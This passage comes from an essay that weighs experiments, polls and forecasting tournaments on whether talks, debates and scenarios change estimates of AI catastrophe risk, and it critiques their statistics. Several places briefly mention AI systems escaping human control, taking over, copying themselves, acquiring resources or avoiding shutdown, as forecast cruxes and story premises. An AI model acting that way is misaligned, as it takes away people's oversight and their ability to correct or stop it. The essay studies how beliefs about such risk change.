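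According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts about job losses from "transformative AI". The texts gave its arrival date as 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that the survey took place in March 2024, and that in each text experts predicted that machines could replace workers from software engineers to nurses.

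Menon and Zhang found that an earlier date generally didn't make people more concerned about losing their jobs. But the three groups that read about the threat were, taken together, more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group. Without the control group, Menon and Zhang might have concluded that such texts don't affect people's worries. An AI workshop that compared a story set in 2028 with the same story set in 2040, without a control group, could miss the story's effect in the same way.

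Individually, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers thought people may have found a distant date more credible. This is possible, but the result doesn't establish that the distant date worked better than the near ones, because two texts with almost the same effect can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The texts had no effect on support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or job retraining.

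If Menon and Zhang's four groups were about equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the margin of error was roughly a fifth of what it would be with Field's 22. Their null results are therefore much more informative than Field's, though they concern the public's judgements about unemployment rather than experts' judgements about catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 members of the public. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, drew attention to its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms.

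A few headlines raised the public's concern about AI catastrophe, while Field found no clear effect of whole passages on experts. The two studies don't show that experts and the public differ, because an effect of the same size could easily have gone undetected in Field's groups of about 22. Greater concern also doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk estimate. Experts may still be harder to influence, because they have heard the arguments before.

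### Felt closeness and judged probability

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of making a scenario more personal. Participants filled in a form about their daily lives, and an AI system used it to write the opening of a story in which something went wrong for them. They continued the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore. The two experiments were about cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and a cyberattack on satellites (894 people), not AI.

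The researchers used two comparison groups in each experiment. One read a finished story on the same broad subject. The other used the same writing system for an unrelated fantasy, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the advantage of the personalised story over each group in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: felt closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
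| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellites: felt closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellites: policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

"Closeness" here means how concrete and personally relevant a problem feels. For example, participants rated from 1 to 9 whether they could see how a satellite attack would affect their daily lives. The average was 7.9 after the personalised story, 7.0 after the finished one and 6.0 after unrelated writing.

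Ashkinaze and colleagues noted that an event can seem distant because it is far away in time or space, because it happens to other people, or because it is unlikely. But their questions about closeness and policy didn't cover how likely the event was, so the experiments can't show whether participants changed their probability estimates. Someone can easily feel close to an event without thinking it likely. For example, a woman who grew up beside a volcano can picture an eruption in detail and correctly believe that there won't be one this century.

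The satellite experiment suggests one way a scenario could change people's priorities without changing their probability estimates. Many participants said they had discovered how much they depend on satellites, for instance when they pay by card or phone. A commuter who realises that an attack would cost her $500 rather than $50 has a good reason to support more spending on satellite security, even if she thinks an attack is no more likely than before. Similarly, an AI researcher who spends an afternoon picturing her own laboratory in an emergency might feel that the risk is more real without changing her estimate of its probability.

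The finished story in the satellite experiment came from a NATO workshop, so it is the closest thing in the study to what workshop participants usually read. Its readers felt about half a standard deviation closer to the problem than people who had written about something unrelated (subtracting one column of the table from the other). Their policy attitudes were only about 0.1 standard deviations more supportive, a difference that could well be due to chance. These figures suggest that an ordinary scenario can make a danger feel close with little effect on what people want done about it.

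The science experiment is harder to interpret because its two stories differed in more than personalisation. Participants who used the system wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of funding cuts, while the others read about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment. Part of the gap between the groups may have arisen because one story was bad news and the other was good news.

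The effect also depended on prior knowledge. In the science experiment, participants who knew little about the subject became somewhat more supportive of funding, while the effect on better-informed participants' attitudes was close to zero. In the satellite experiment, the better-informed participants changed too, but less than the others. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspected that people had firmer views on science funding because it had received about 30 times as much news coverage as the satellite topic. If that is the reason, AI researchers' views on AI policy should be hard to change, since many of them have argued about it for years. But these experiments counted participants as better informed if they rated their own familiarity at 3 or more out of 7, which is far below expertise.

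Some participants resisted the personalised stories for much the same reason that Field's experts resisted their reading. One called the satellite scenario "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and implausibility was the most common complaint in that experiment. Concrete details help people picture an event, but people may also reject a scenario because they find specific details implausible.

Scenarios can also change which harms people think of. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), researchers compared a control group with people who read stories and people who also discussed them interactively, and sorted the harms that each group listed into 17 types. In the control group, three types made up 79% of the answers. The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy,

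*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers that belong to type *i*. A list with an entropy of *H* is as varied as one divided equally among 2 to the power of *H* types. By that measure the control group's answers were as varied as 5 equally common types, the readers' answers as 7.6, and the answers of those who also had a discussion as 13.

The larger gain came with the discussion, which Field's experts and Menon and Zhang's participants didn't have. Tests of reading alone may therefore underestimate a workshop's effect, at least on the range of dangers people consider. Support theory would predict that a longer list of harms also makes harm as a whole seem more likely, but this comparison measured only the variety of harms, not how likely people thought they were.

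## Before-and-after surveys of people who heard the case for AI risk

Field's experts read alone and rated their agreement with statements. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares asked for probabilities from an audience that heard an hour of argument about AI risk and could question the speaker. The event was a book talk, and nobody wrote or acted out a scenario. But Kestin and Soares asked the same people for the same probability before and after the talk, which most workshop organisers haven't done.

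### The book talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. He summarised the argument for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who works in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human data and may understand human goals better. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

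Attendees answered an anonymous online poll before and after the event. The main question used AI Impacts' wording about human extinction or disempowerment, but added the assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention. Attendees chose one of seven probability ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%. They also rated their confidence in that answer and said whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

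About 180 people attended. The first poll got 129 responses and the second 113, and Kestin and Soares matched 89 people who had answered both:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median range | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean, using the middle of each range | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| People who gave 40% or more | 57% | 65% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority | 73% | 85% |

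Of the 89, 29 chose a higher range the second time, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

Only about an hour passed between the two polls, so outside news had almost no time to affect the answers. Random changes are also a poor explanation, because they should have moved about as many people down as up. If a coin toss had decided the direction for each of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 or more would have gone up about once in 17,000 tries. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 against the coin-toss explanation. This is strong evidence that something pushed the answers upwards, but the ratio would be the same whether people found the argument good or wanted to please the speaker.

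People also had to assume when answering that nobody would restrain the companies, so a higher answer doesn't necessarily mean a higher estimate for the actual world.

### How the median rose by 20 points and the mean by 6

Kestin and Soares counted everyone in the 40–60% range as 50% and everyone in the 60–80% range as 70%. When the median moved up one range, it therefore had to rise by 20 points.

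With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer in order of size. Before the talk, at least 45 people answered below 60%, and afterwards at most 44 did. Just one person could have caused this change. If exactly 45 people start below 60%, and one of them moves from the 40–60% range to the next one up while everyone else gives the same answer as before, the median goes from 50% to 70%, but the mean rises by only 20/89, or about 0.2 percentage points.

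Far more than one person at Harvard changed their answer, but most attendees ticked the same box twice, and the mean includes their unchanged answers. Reporting only that the median rose from 50% to 70% could easily give the false impression that a typical attendee became 20 points more worried. A few people did change their minds a lot. The middles of neighbouring ranges are at most 20 points apart, so if everyone who changed their answer had moved by only one range, the mean could have risen by at most 5.8 points. It rose by 6.4, so at least one person must have gone up by two ranges or more.

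The ranges also hide some changes and exaggerate others. Someone who went from 41% to 59% counts as unchanged, while someone who went from 59% to 61% counts as having moved 20 points. This would be a bigger problem with AI researchers, whose median answer to AI Impacts in 2023 was 5%, because the lowest range would hide large changes in a small risk. The freight researchers' confidence scale would also hide such changes.

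### What ten self-described experts can tell us

The second poll asked how much people had heard or read, before that day, about arguments that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. The more familiar they were with the arguments, the less their estimates rose:

| Familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
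| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The one remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before, and moved up.

It would be easy to conclude from the bottom row that events like this don't make experts more worried. But ten people are too few to show that. Let *q* be the true share of such experts who would move up after a talk like this one. The chance that none of ten would do so is (1 − *q*)¹⁰:

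| True share who would move up | Chance that none of ten does |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 31% | 2.5% |
| 60% | 0.01% |

The upper end of an exact 95% interval is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

(1 − *q*)¹⁰ = 0.025, so *q* = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.31.

The result is therefore compatible with experts moving up at any true rate from zero to about 31%, which rules out the 60% seen among newcomers. Experts could still move up as often as the next most familiar group, at 22%, because at that rate about 8% of groups of ten would contain nobody who moved up.

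Anyone who started in the top range couldn't move up. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and people's first estimates, so the experts probably didn't start much higher than the others. But a few of the ten may still have started above 95%. If three did, only seven could have moved up, and the upper limit would rise to about 41%.

The evidence that experts became less worried is even weaker, because it comes from two people. If each had been equally likely to become more or less worried, both would have become less worried a quarter of the time. This is the *p*-value of 0.25 that Kestin and Soares report, from a one-sided test for a fall among the experts. They tested for a rise in every other group. A two-sided test, which allows for a change in either direction, would give 0.5.

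They suggest that experts were better able to follow up the objections Kestin raised, such as the one about language models. That is possible, and they call the finding tentative. The ten people had also rated their own knowledge of the arguments, so a retired lawyer who had read every book on the subject could reasonably have ticked "expert level" without being an AI researcher.

Because people rated their familiarity only after the talk, the talk may have affected the ratings. Someone who had just heard three arguments that were new to her might decide that she had known only "a little", and someone who recognised all three might rate herself an expert. This would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were, and experts less so. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 60% and zero.

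The 32 people who knew "a great deal" are better evidence about well-informed audiences. Seven moved up and one moved down. If they are at all typical, already knowing the arguments makes people less likely to change their views, but some still do.

### Other explanations for the rise

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was probably unrepresentative, because people chose to attend an evening talk with an alarming title. The audience's median estimate before anyone had spoken was 50%, ten times the 2023 figure for AI researchers, though the questions differed slightly. Self-selection limits how far the result applies to other people, as it does for the volunteers who played Intelligence Rising, but it can't by itself make someone's second answer higher than their first.

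Forty people, almost a third of those who started, answered the first poll but not the second, which could have distorted the measured change. Some may have thought the talk was nonsense and walked out. If all 40 had answered again without changing their minds, the average rise would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. To cancel the rise, their worry would have had to fall by about 14 points on average. That seems unlikely, so the missing answers probably inflated the rise but didn't create it. Kestin and Soares mention that incomplete responses could bias the results, but they don't compare the 40 people's first answers with everyone else's, which would have been a simple check.

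The distortion can be worse when organisers don't match each person's answers before and after. In June 2023 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark debated Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell before a Canadian audience, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Support for the motion was 67% beforehand and 64% afterwards. But Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, noted that the voting system had broken down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and nobody knows how many people replied. If no one had changed their mind, but 60% of supporters and 68% of opponents had answered the email, support would still have fallen from 67% to 64%.

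The organiser, Munk Debates (2023), said in a summary that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the votes don't show this either. Support would also have fallen by three points if 20% of the audience had switched from yes to no and 17% from no to yes, and 37% would then have changed sides. At Harvard, where the same people's answers could be compared, 39% changed their answer.

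Demand effects, in which participants work out what a researcher hopes to find and supply it, are harder to rule out. The Harvard audience had just spent an hour with an author whose position was clear from the title of his book, and the organisers had told them that the poll would compare their views before and after. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to give higher estimates, and that anonymity reduces this pressure but doesn't eliminate it. Most people gave the same answer twice, so the pressure can't have been overwhelming. But newcomers had the least reason to trust their own first answer and may have deferred to the speaker more than others did, which would produce much the same gradient as learning.

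Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that people really changed their beliefs, because those whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. This suggests that people weren't just humouring the speaker, but a fluent speaker can make listeners both more worried and more confident whether or not his arguments are sound. Newcomers' confidence rose most, by 0.8 points on the five-point scale, after hearing one advocate for an hour, so some of them may have become overconfident.

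Kestin and Soares say much less about the effect of being asked twice, which they discuss only as part of social pressure. But people who had never estimated the chance of human extinction gave their first answer in a few moments, and some would have revised it after an hour alone. The 24 people who answered only the second poll offer a rough check, since they hadn't been asked before. If their estimates were similar to those of the other 89, the first poll probably had little influence. However, their answers don't appear in the paper, and they may have differed in other ways, such as arriving late.

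Finally, Soares gave the talk, wrote the book and co-wrote the paper, and Kestin moderated the discussion. They disclose these roles but don't discuss them among the study's limitations. Their interest in the result may have influenced which questions they asked, how they interpreted the answers, and whether a paper appeared at all. It doesn't make the numbers wrong, and they published the full breakdown by familiarity, including the row that went against the speaker.

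### When people rate their own change

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson reported a much larger response to a much shorter presentation. He randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about AI risk. Twenty were his friends and family, and he paid the other 80 through the recruitment site Prolific. They spent an average of about three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

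Wilson asked participants whether the reading had affected their concern, but did not measure their concern beforehand. He offered five answers: less concerned, no change, and slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Someone who picked an answer at random would have reported greater concern 60% of the time and less concern 20% of the time. The survey also had no comparison group that read nothing or read about something else.

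One of the four texts was a scenario in which companies keep releasing more powerful AI systems until humans can no longer regain control. Its readers reported the largest increase in concern, 1.88 on a scale where 3 means "much more concerned". The smallest increase for any text was 1.24. With about 25 readers per text, the differences between the four could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.179). Wilson also calculated a Cohen's *f* of 0.228 and took it to mean that the texts had a moderate effect on concern. But this statistic measures how much the four texts differed from each other, so it would have been zero if they had all raised concern by the same amount, however large.

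Self-rated change is a separate problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) explained that people who are asked how their attitude changed often report the attitude itself. In one of their experiments, Americans read about a Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. Other participants read about him with or without the accusation and rated how likely they were to support him. The accusation lowered Republicans' support by about two points on a seven-point scale but made almost no difference among Democrats, presumably because Democrats wouldn't have voted for him anyway. The groups were small, but the pattern wasn't confined to one politician. According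 to the paper's corrections, *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, self-rated change pointed in the opposite direction from the experimental result in 12 of 20 comparisons.

Something similar may have happened in Wilson's survey. A reader who had worried about AI for years, and learned nothing new in three minutes, might tick "much more concerned" because she had no other way to say on the form that she was very concerned. When Graham and Coppock let people state their attitude first, the share who reported any change fell by 10 percentage points. The fall was larger among supporters of the two parties than among independents, so it might be smaller for a less partisan subject such as AI. But people also seem to overstate changes in their fears about health. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* reports that after a new COVID variant emerged, 39% of people asked directly about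 change said they were more concerned. The figure was only 17% when the company asked how concerned people were and how concerned they would have been without the news.

Self-ratings can also miss real changes. Graham and Coppock cite research showing that people misremember their old views as closer to their present ones than they were. An expert whose estimate rises from 5% to 15% over an afternoon may sincerely say she always thought it was about 15%. Recording her estimate both before and after would reveal the change.

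The gap between Wilson's 79% and the 33% who moved up at Harvard doesn't show that one case was more persuasive than the other. Wilson's readers could report a slight increase in concern, while Kestin and Soares's audience counted as moving up only if they chose a higher range of probabilities. The Harvard audience had also heard more about the subject beforehand, and 60% of those who had heard only a little moved up.

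Overstatement probably doesn't explain all of Wilson's result, because recorded ratings of concern can rise sharply too. In *AI x-risk in the news*, members of the public rated their concern from 0 to 10 before and after seeing a media item about the risk. Among those shown an item from *The Economist*, the median rose by more than 2.5 points.

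## Long debates between AI experts and superforecasters

A one-hour talk at Harvard mostly changed the views of people who knew little about the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two tests in which AI experts and superforecasters spent weeks or months trying to understand and persuade each other. Neither included a scenario workshop, but if a forecaster's estimate hardly changes after 80 hours of reading and debate, organisers need a good reason to expect an afternoon workshop to change it more.

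### Four months of argument in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar threats. Over four stages they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised their forecasts. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted what the other participants would say.

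Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median estimates for AI:

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

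Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views once there is little risk of an embarrassing result. In support of the second explanation, they reported that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first finding can also be explained without this bias, since someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

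The debate may also have been less intense than its length suggests. In the comments under the announcement, one participant said he had never had a conversation that changed both people's views when replies came hours or days apart. Another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. A third commenter gave the dropout rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If those figures are right, many of the experts had left by the end and could no longer try to persuade anyone.

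### Eight weeks of closer contact

Rosenberg and colleagues designed their 2023 project partly to find out whether better conversations would make a difference. They used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. One side was 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other was 11 AI safety researchers and generalists with a good knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction by 2100, or a collapse beginning by then and lasting at least a million years.

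The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history. Most of them later questioned AI risk specialists, including one from Google DeepMind, in three one-hour sessions. The two groups debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's position and looked for questions that might settle the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, as long as 20 games of Intelligence Rising, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

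| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two sides still disagreed. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledged that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

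In percentage points, the gap between the two medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9. But percentage points make changes among the sceptics almost invisible, because even doubling an estimate of 0.1% adds only a tenth of a point. Log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), are a fairer scale for comparing shifts in small and large probabilities. Before the project, the gap in log-odds was

ln(0.25/0.75) − ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ 5.8,

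and afterwards it was about 5.3. On this scale it shrank by only 8%.

### Who moved, and why

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs:

| Before | After | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | More weight on futures in which AI takes over but people survive |
| 60% | 30% | Growing public awareness, which made a slowdown more likely |
| 25% | 20% | A more serious reaction to the risk than expected |
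| 22.9% | 17.5% | New evidence that early humans were less deadly to related species than the participant had thought |
| 21% | 18% | More thought about regulation, which now seemed fairly likely |
| 4% | 2.4% | None |

The project ran through April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, when politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute three of the six changes to this attention. The six estimates fell by a total of 55 percentage points, and those three changes (the second, third and fifth rows) account for 38 of them. If the researchers had recorded only the estimates, the debate would have appeared to reassure the concerned group, even though most of the fall may have come from the attention to AI risk outside the project.

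The split isn't exact. The participant who went from 21% to 18% mentioned thinking more deeply about regulation, which the project may have prompted. People can also be wrong about why, or how much, they changed their minds. Still, for these three people, the political reaction to the new systems seems to have mattered more than the systems themselves. An organiser who ran a workshop that spring, and assumed that a powerful new model would make everyone more worried, might have credited the workshop with any fall in the estimates, even though the news could also have caused one.

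The participant in the first row credited the discussions but didn't become much more optimistic. The ten points went to a future in which AI takes control without wiping people out, which most people would also consider a disaster.

Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. One of the five went from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering that conflict might arise while AI systems have growing control over people but aren't yet clearly superior to them. Another went from 0.1% to 0.2%, partly because they realised that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction came later.

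The largest proportional increase, from 0.000001% to 0.0001%, began with a question the participant raised on a call. How likely was it that events in the next seven years would change the forecast? The participant thought the chance was about 50%, and that the change would almost certainly be upwards. But a consistent forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later:

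*p* today = *q* × *p* if she changes her mind + (1 − *q*) × *p* if she doesn't,

where *q* is the chance that she changes her mind. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she will move to 0.0001%. Her estimate today should then be at least 0.00005%, which is 50 times what this participant had originally written. The estimate rose because of a contradiction between two of the participant's own beliefs, and a workshop could expose such contradictions without teaching anyone a new fact about AI.

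The sceptics' mean fell, but it would have risen slightly without the participant who went from 3% to 2%. Measured in log-odds, the ten sceptics who hadn't made a typing error became more worried on average, but without the hundredfold increase they would have become slightly less worried.

### Would scenarios have worked better than arguments?

These results could mean that experts with settled views won't change them after a one-day workshop. The sceptics had far more exposure to the case for AI risk than any workshop provides, and many of their objections would also apply to scenarios. They thought that a long chain of things would have to go wrong before humanity died out, and that theories about AI deserved little weight without real examples. A detailed story about an AI catastrophe describes such a chain and has no real example behind it, so some sceptics might leave the workshop more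 convinced that disaster needs too many steps to be likely.

Even real events might not change the participants' estimates much. They searched for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If so, the median sceptic expected their estimate to rise from 0.1% to 0.25%, and the median concerned participant from 22.9% to 30.5%. An imaginary discovery in a role-play is unlikely to affect a sceptic more than a real one would. However, people don't always predict their own reactions well. The concerned participants often said that particular policies would make little difference to their estimates, but some later changed them substantially because of political attention.

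Alternatively, debates and scenarios may work differently, in which case the weak effect of debate is little evidence about the effect of scenarios. A debate encourages participants to rebut every claim, and they may feel that they represent a side. In a scenario workshop, they accept the premise for a few hours and work out what follows. Tetlock's political experts raised their probabilities after unpacking possible futures, although nobody had argued that those futures were likely.

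Scenarios might also be better suited to the two groups' central disagreement, which was about how soon AI would transform the world. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities (40% and 30%) to a wider set of terrible outcomes from AI within the next thousand years. A careful story about how powerful AI might take over in a few years could therefore address their disagreement more directly than a general argument that AI is dangerous. If it convinced a sceptic that events could move that fast, her estimate of the risk by 2100 might rise a lot, though her estimate for the next thousand years might hardly change.

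The project gives some evidence on how experts react to a described future. The researchers asked how likely an existential catastrophe would be if, by 2030, AI systems had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. The concerned participants' median answer was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they later spent about an hour on it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from at most 6% to at least 90%. These forecasts are conditional, so they don't show that anyone's overall estimate changed. But the experts' views about this particular future were evidently much less stable than their overall estimates, and it looked less dangerous to them after more thought. A short exercise that recorded only first reactions could have given the opposite impression.

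In all, the participants considered more than 30 hypothetical developments, and the sceptics' median barely rose. This counts somewhat against the idea that merely thinking about more futures pushes everyone's estimates up. The hypotheticals weren't full scenarios, though, and the researchers had a safeguard. They checked whether each participant's answers fitted together, using the rule that

*P*(*crux*) × *P*(*catastrophe* given *crux*) ≤ *P*(*catastrophe*),

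and asked for a revision if they didn't. Only 6 of 647 sets of answers still broke the rule at the end. A workshop without such checks might inflate the estimates of the same people.

The first reading is the more plausible one for confirmed sceptics, because their reasons for rejecting the arguments are also reasons to discount a story. It has less support for the concerned participants, who spent less time on the project and received no comparable reading list from the other side. The project offers almost no evidence about experts with moderate or uncertain views, because of how the researchers chose the participants.

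### People chosen because they disagreed

The sceptics had finished the 2022 tournament with estimates below 1%. Anyone whom the tournament had persuaded to go much higher was ineligible for the second project. The researchers therefore selected sceptics whom months of argument had not moved, and two more months did not change their views. On the other side, the researchers looked for people who could present the concerned view well, and such people have probably heard and answered most of the usual objections.

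This was sensible for a study of why people disagree, but it makes the project a hard test of whether people can change their minds. No participant started with an estimate between 4% and 9%, a range that includes the 5% median AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey by AI Impacts. A researcher who says 5% because she has never thought hard about the question may be much easier to persuade than someone who has defended 0.1% or 30% for months.

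The groups were also too small to rule out modest effects. None of the 11 concerned participants became more worried, but there would be about a 9% chance of that result even if one in five such people became more worried after a project like this. There was no comparison group either. If the political news lowered everyone's estimates, it might have hidden a rise in some of them caused by the discussions.

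### Were the forecasters right to stand firm?

Refusing to move is a virtue if the other side is wrong. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened, which was a surprisingly high score on three tests of AI systems and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025:

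| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On all four, the superforecasters would have done better if they had moved towards the experts. Judging by the ratio between the columns, each result alone favours the experts' picture of AI progress by between two and four to one. Multiplying these ratios would give about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them, so the combined evidence is probably closer in strength to a single result.

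The experts' advantage may also have come from a general tendency to expect fast change. That tendency made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across the questions whose outcomes were known, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change.

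The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so these results don't show who was right about extinction. A superforecaster who now accepts that she underestimated the speed of AI progress has a reason to expect powerful systems sooner, but she still has to judge how dangerous they would be.

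### How estimates changed as AI advanced

Experts do change their forecasts when AI surprises them, although this can be hard to tell from ordinary surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares a 2018 paper, in which researchers' median date for human-level AI was 2061, with the 2023 survey, in which it was 2047. It leaves open whether researchers had learned from events or were following the old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away. The habit alone can't explain the whole change, because people who always say "in 20 years" give a later date each time they are asked, and the median moved 14 years earlier. But different people may have answered the two surveys, so it helps to follow the same people over time.

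On the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, experts and superforecasters moved closer together without any organised debate. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the gap between their average ratings of AI's impact by 2040 roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 points, as the superforecasters' ratings caught up with the experts'. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity, grew from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

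On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. In the tournament, they had predicted that AI would win a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal in 2035, while the experts had predicted 2030. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. The panel and the tournament had different members, so this doesn't prove that individuals changed their minds. But it fits what the sceptics said in 2023, that real demonstrations would influence them more than theory.

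Forecasters who have put a lot of work into a scenario also revise their forecasts in response to events. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their forecasts for human-level AI later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would prefer to its entire staff of human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

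None of these forecasts is a risk estimate. The superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact by more than the experts had, but they were still more optimistic about its effects. In the 2026 survey, 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts.

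## What a study that could settle the question would need

Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised their expectations of AI within nine months without attending a workshop. A trial therefore has to compare experts who attend a workshop with similar experts who don't, over the same months. Every study so far has lacked a comparison group, questions about the probability of harm, or enough experts. One trial could have all three, though finding enough experts would be hard.

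### One trial from invitation to follow-up

Suppose a team wants to find out whether a four-hour tabletop exercise on AI changes experts' risk estimates. It could proceed like this:

1. The researchers list suitable experts using a written definition. Saeri and colleagues, for example, required at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk.
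2. They invite everyone on the list to a workshop on one of two dates about six months apart, and ask them to keep both free.
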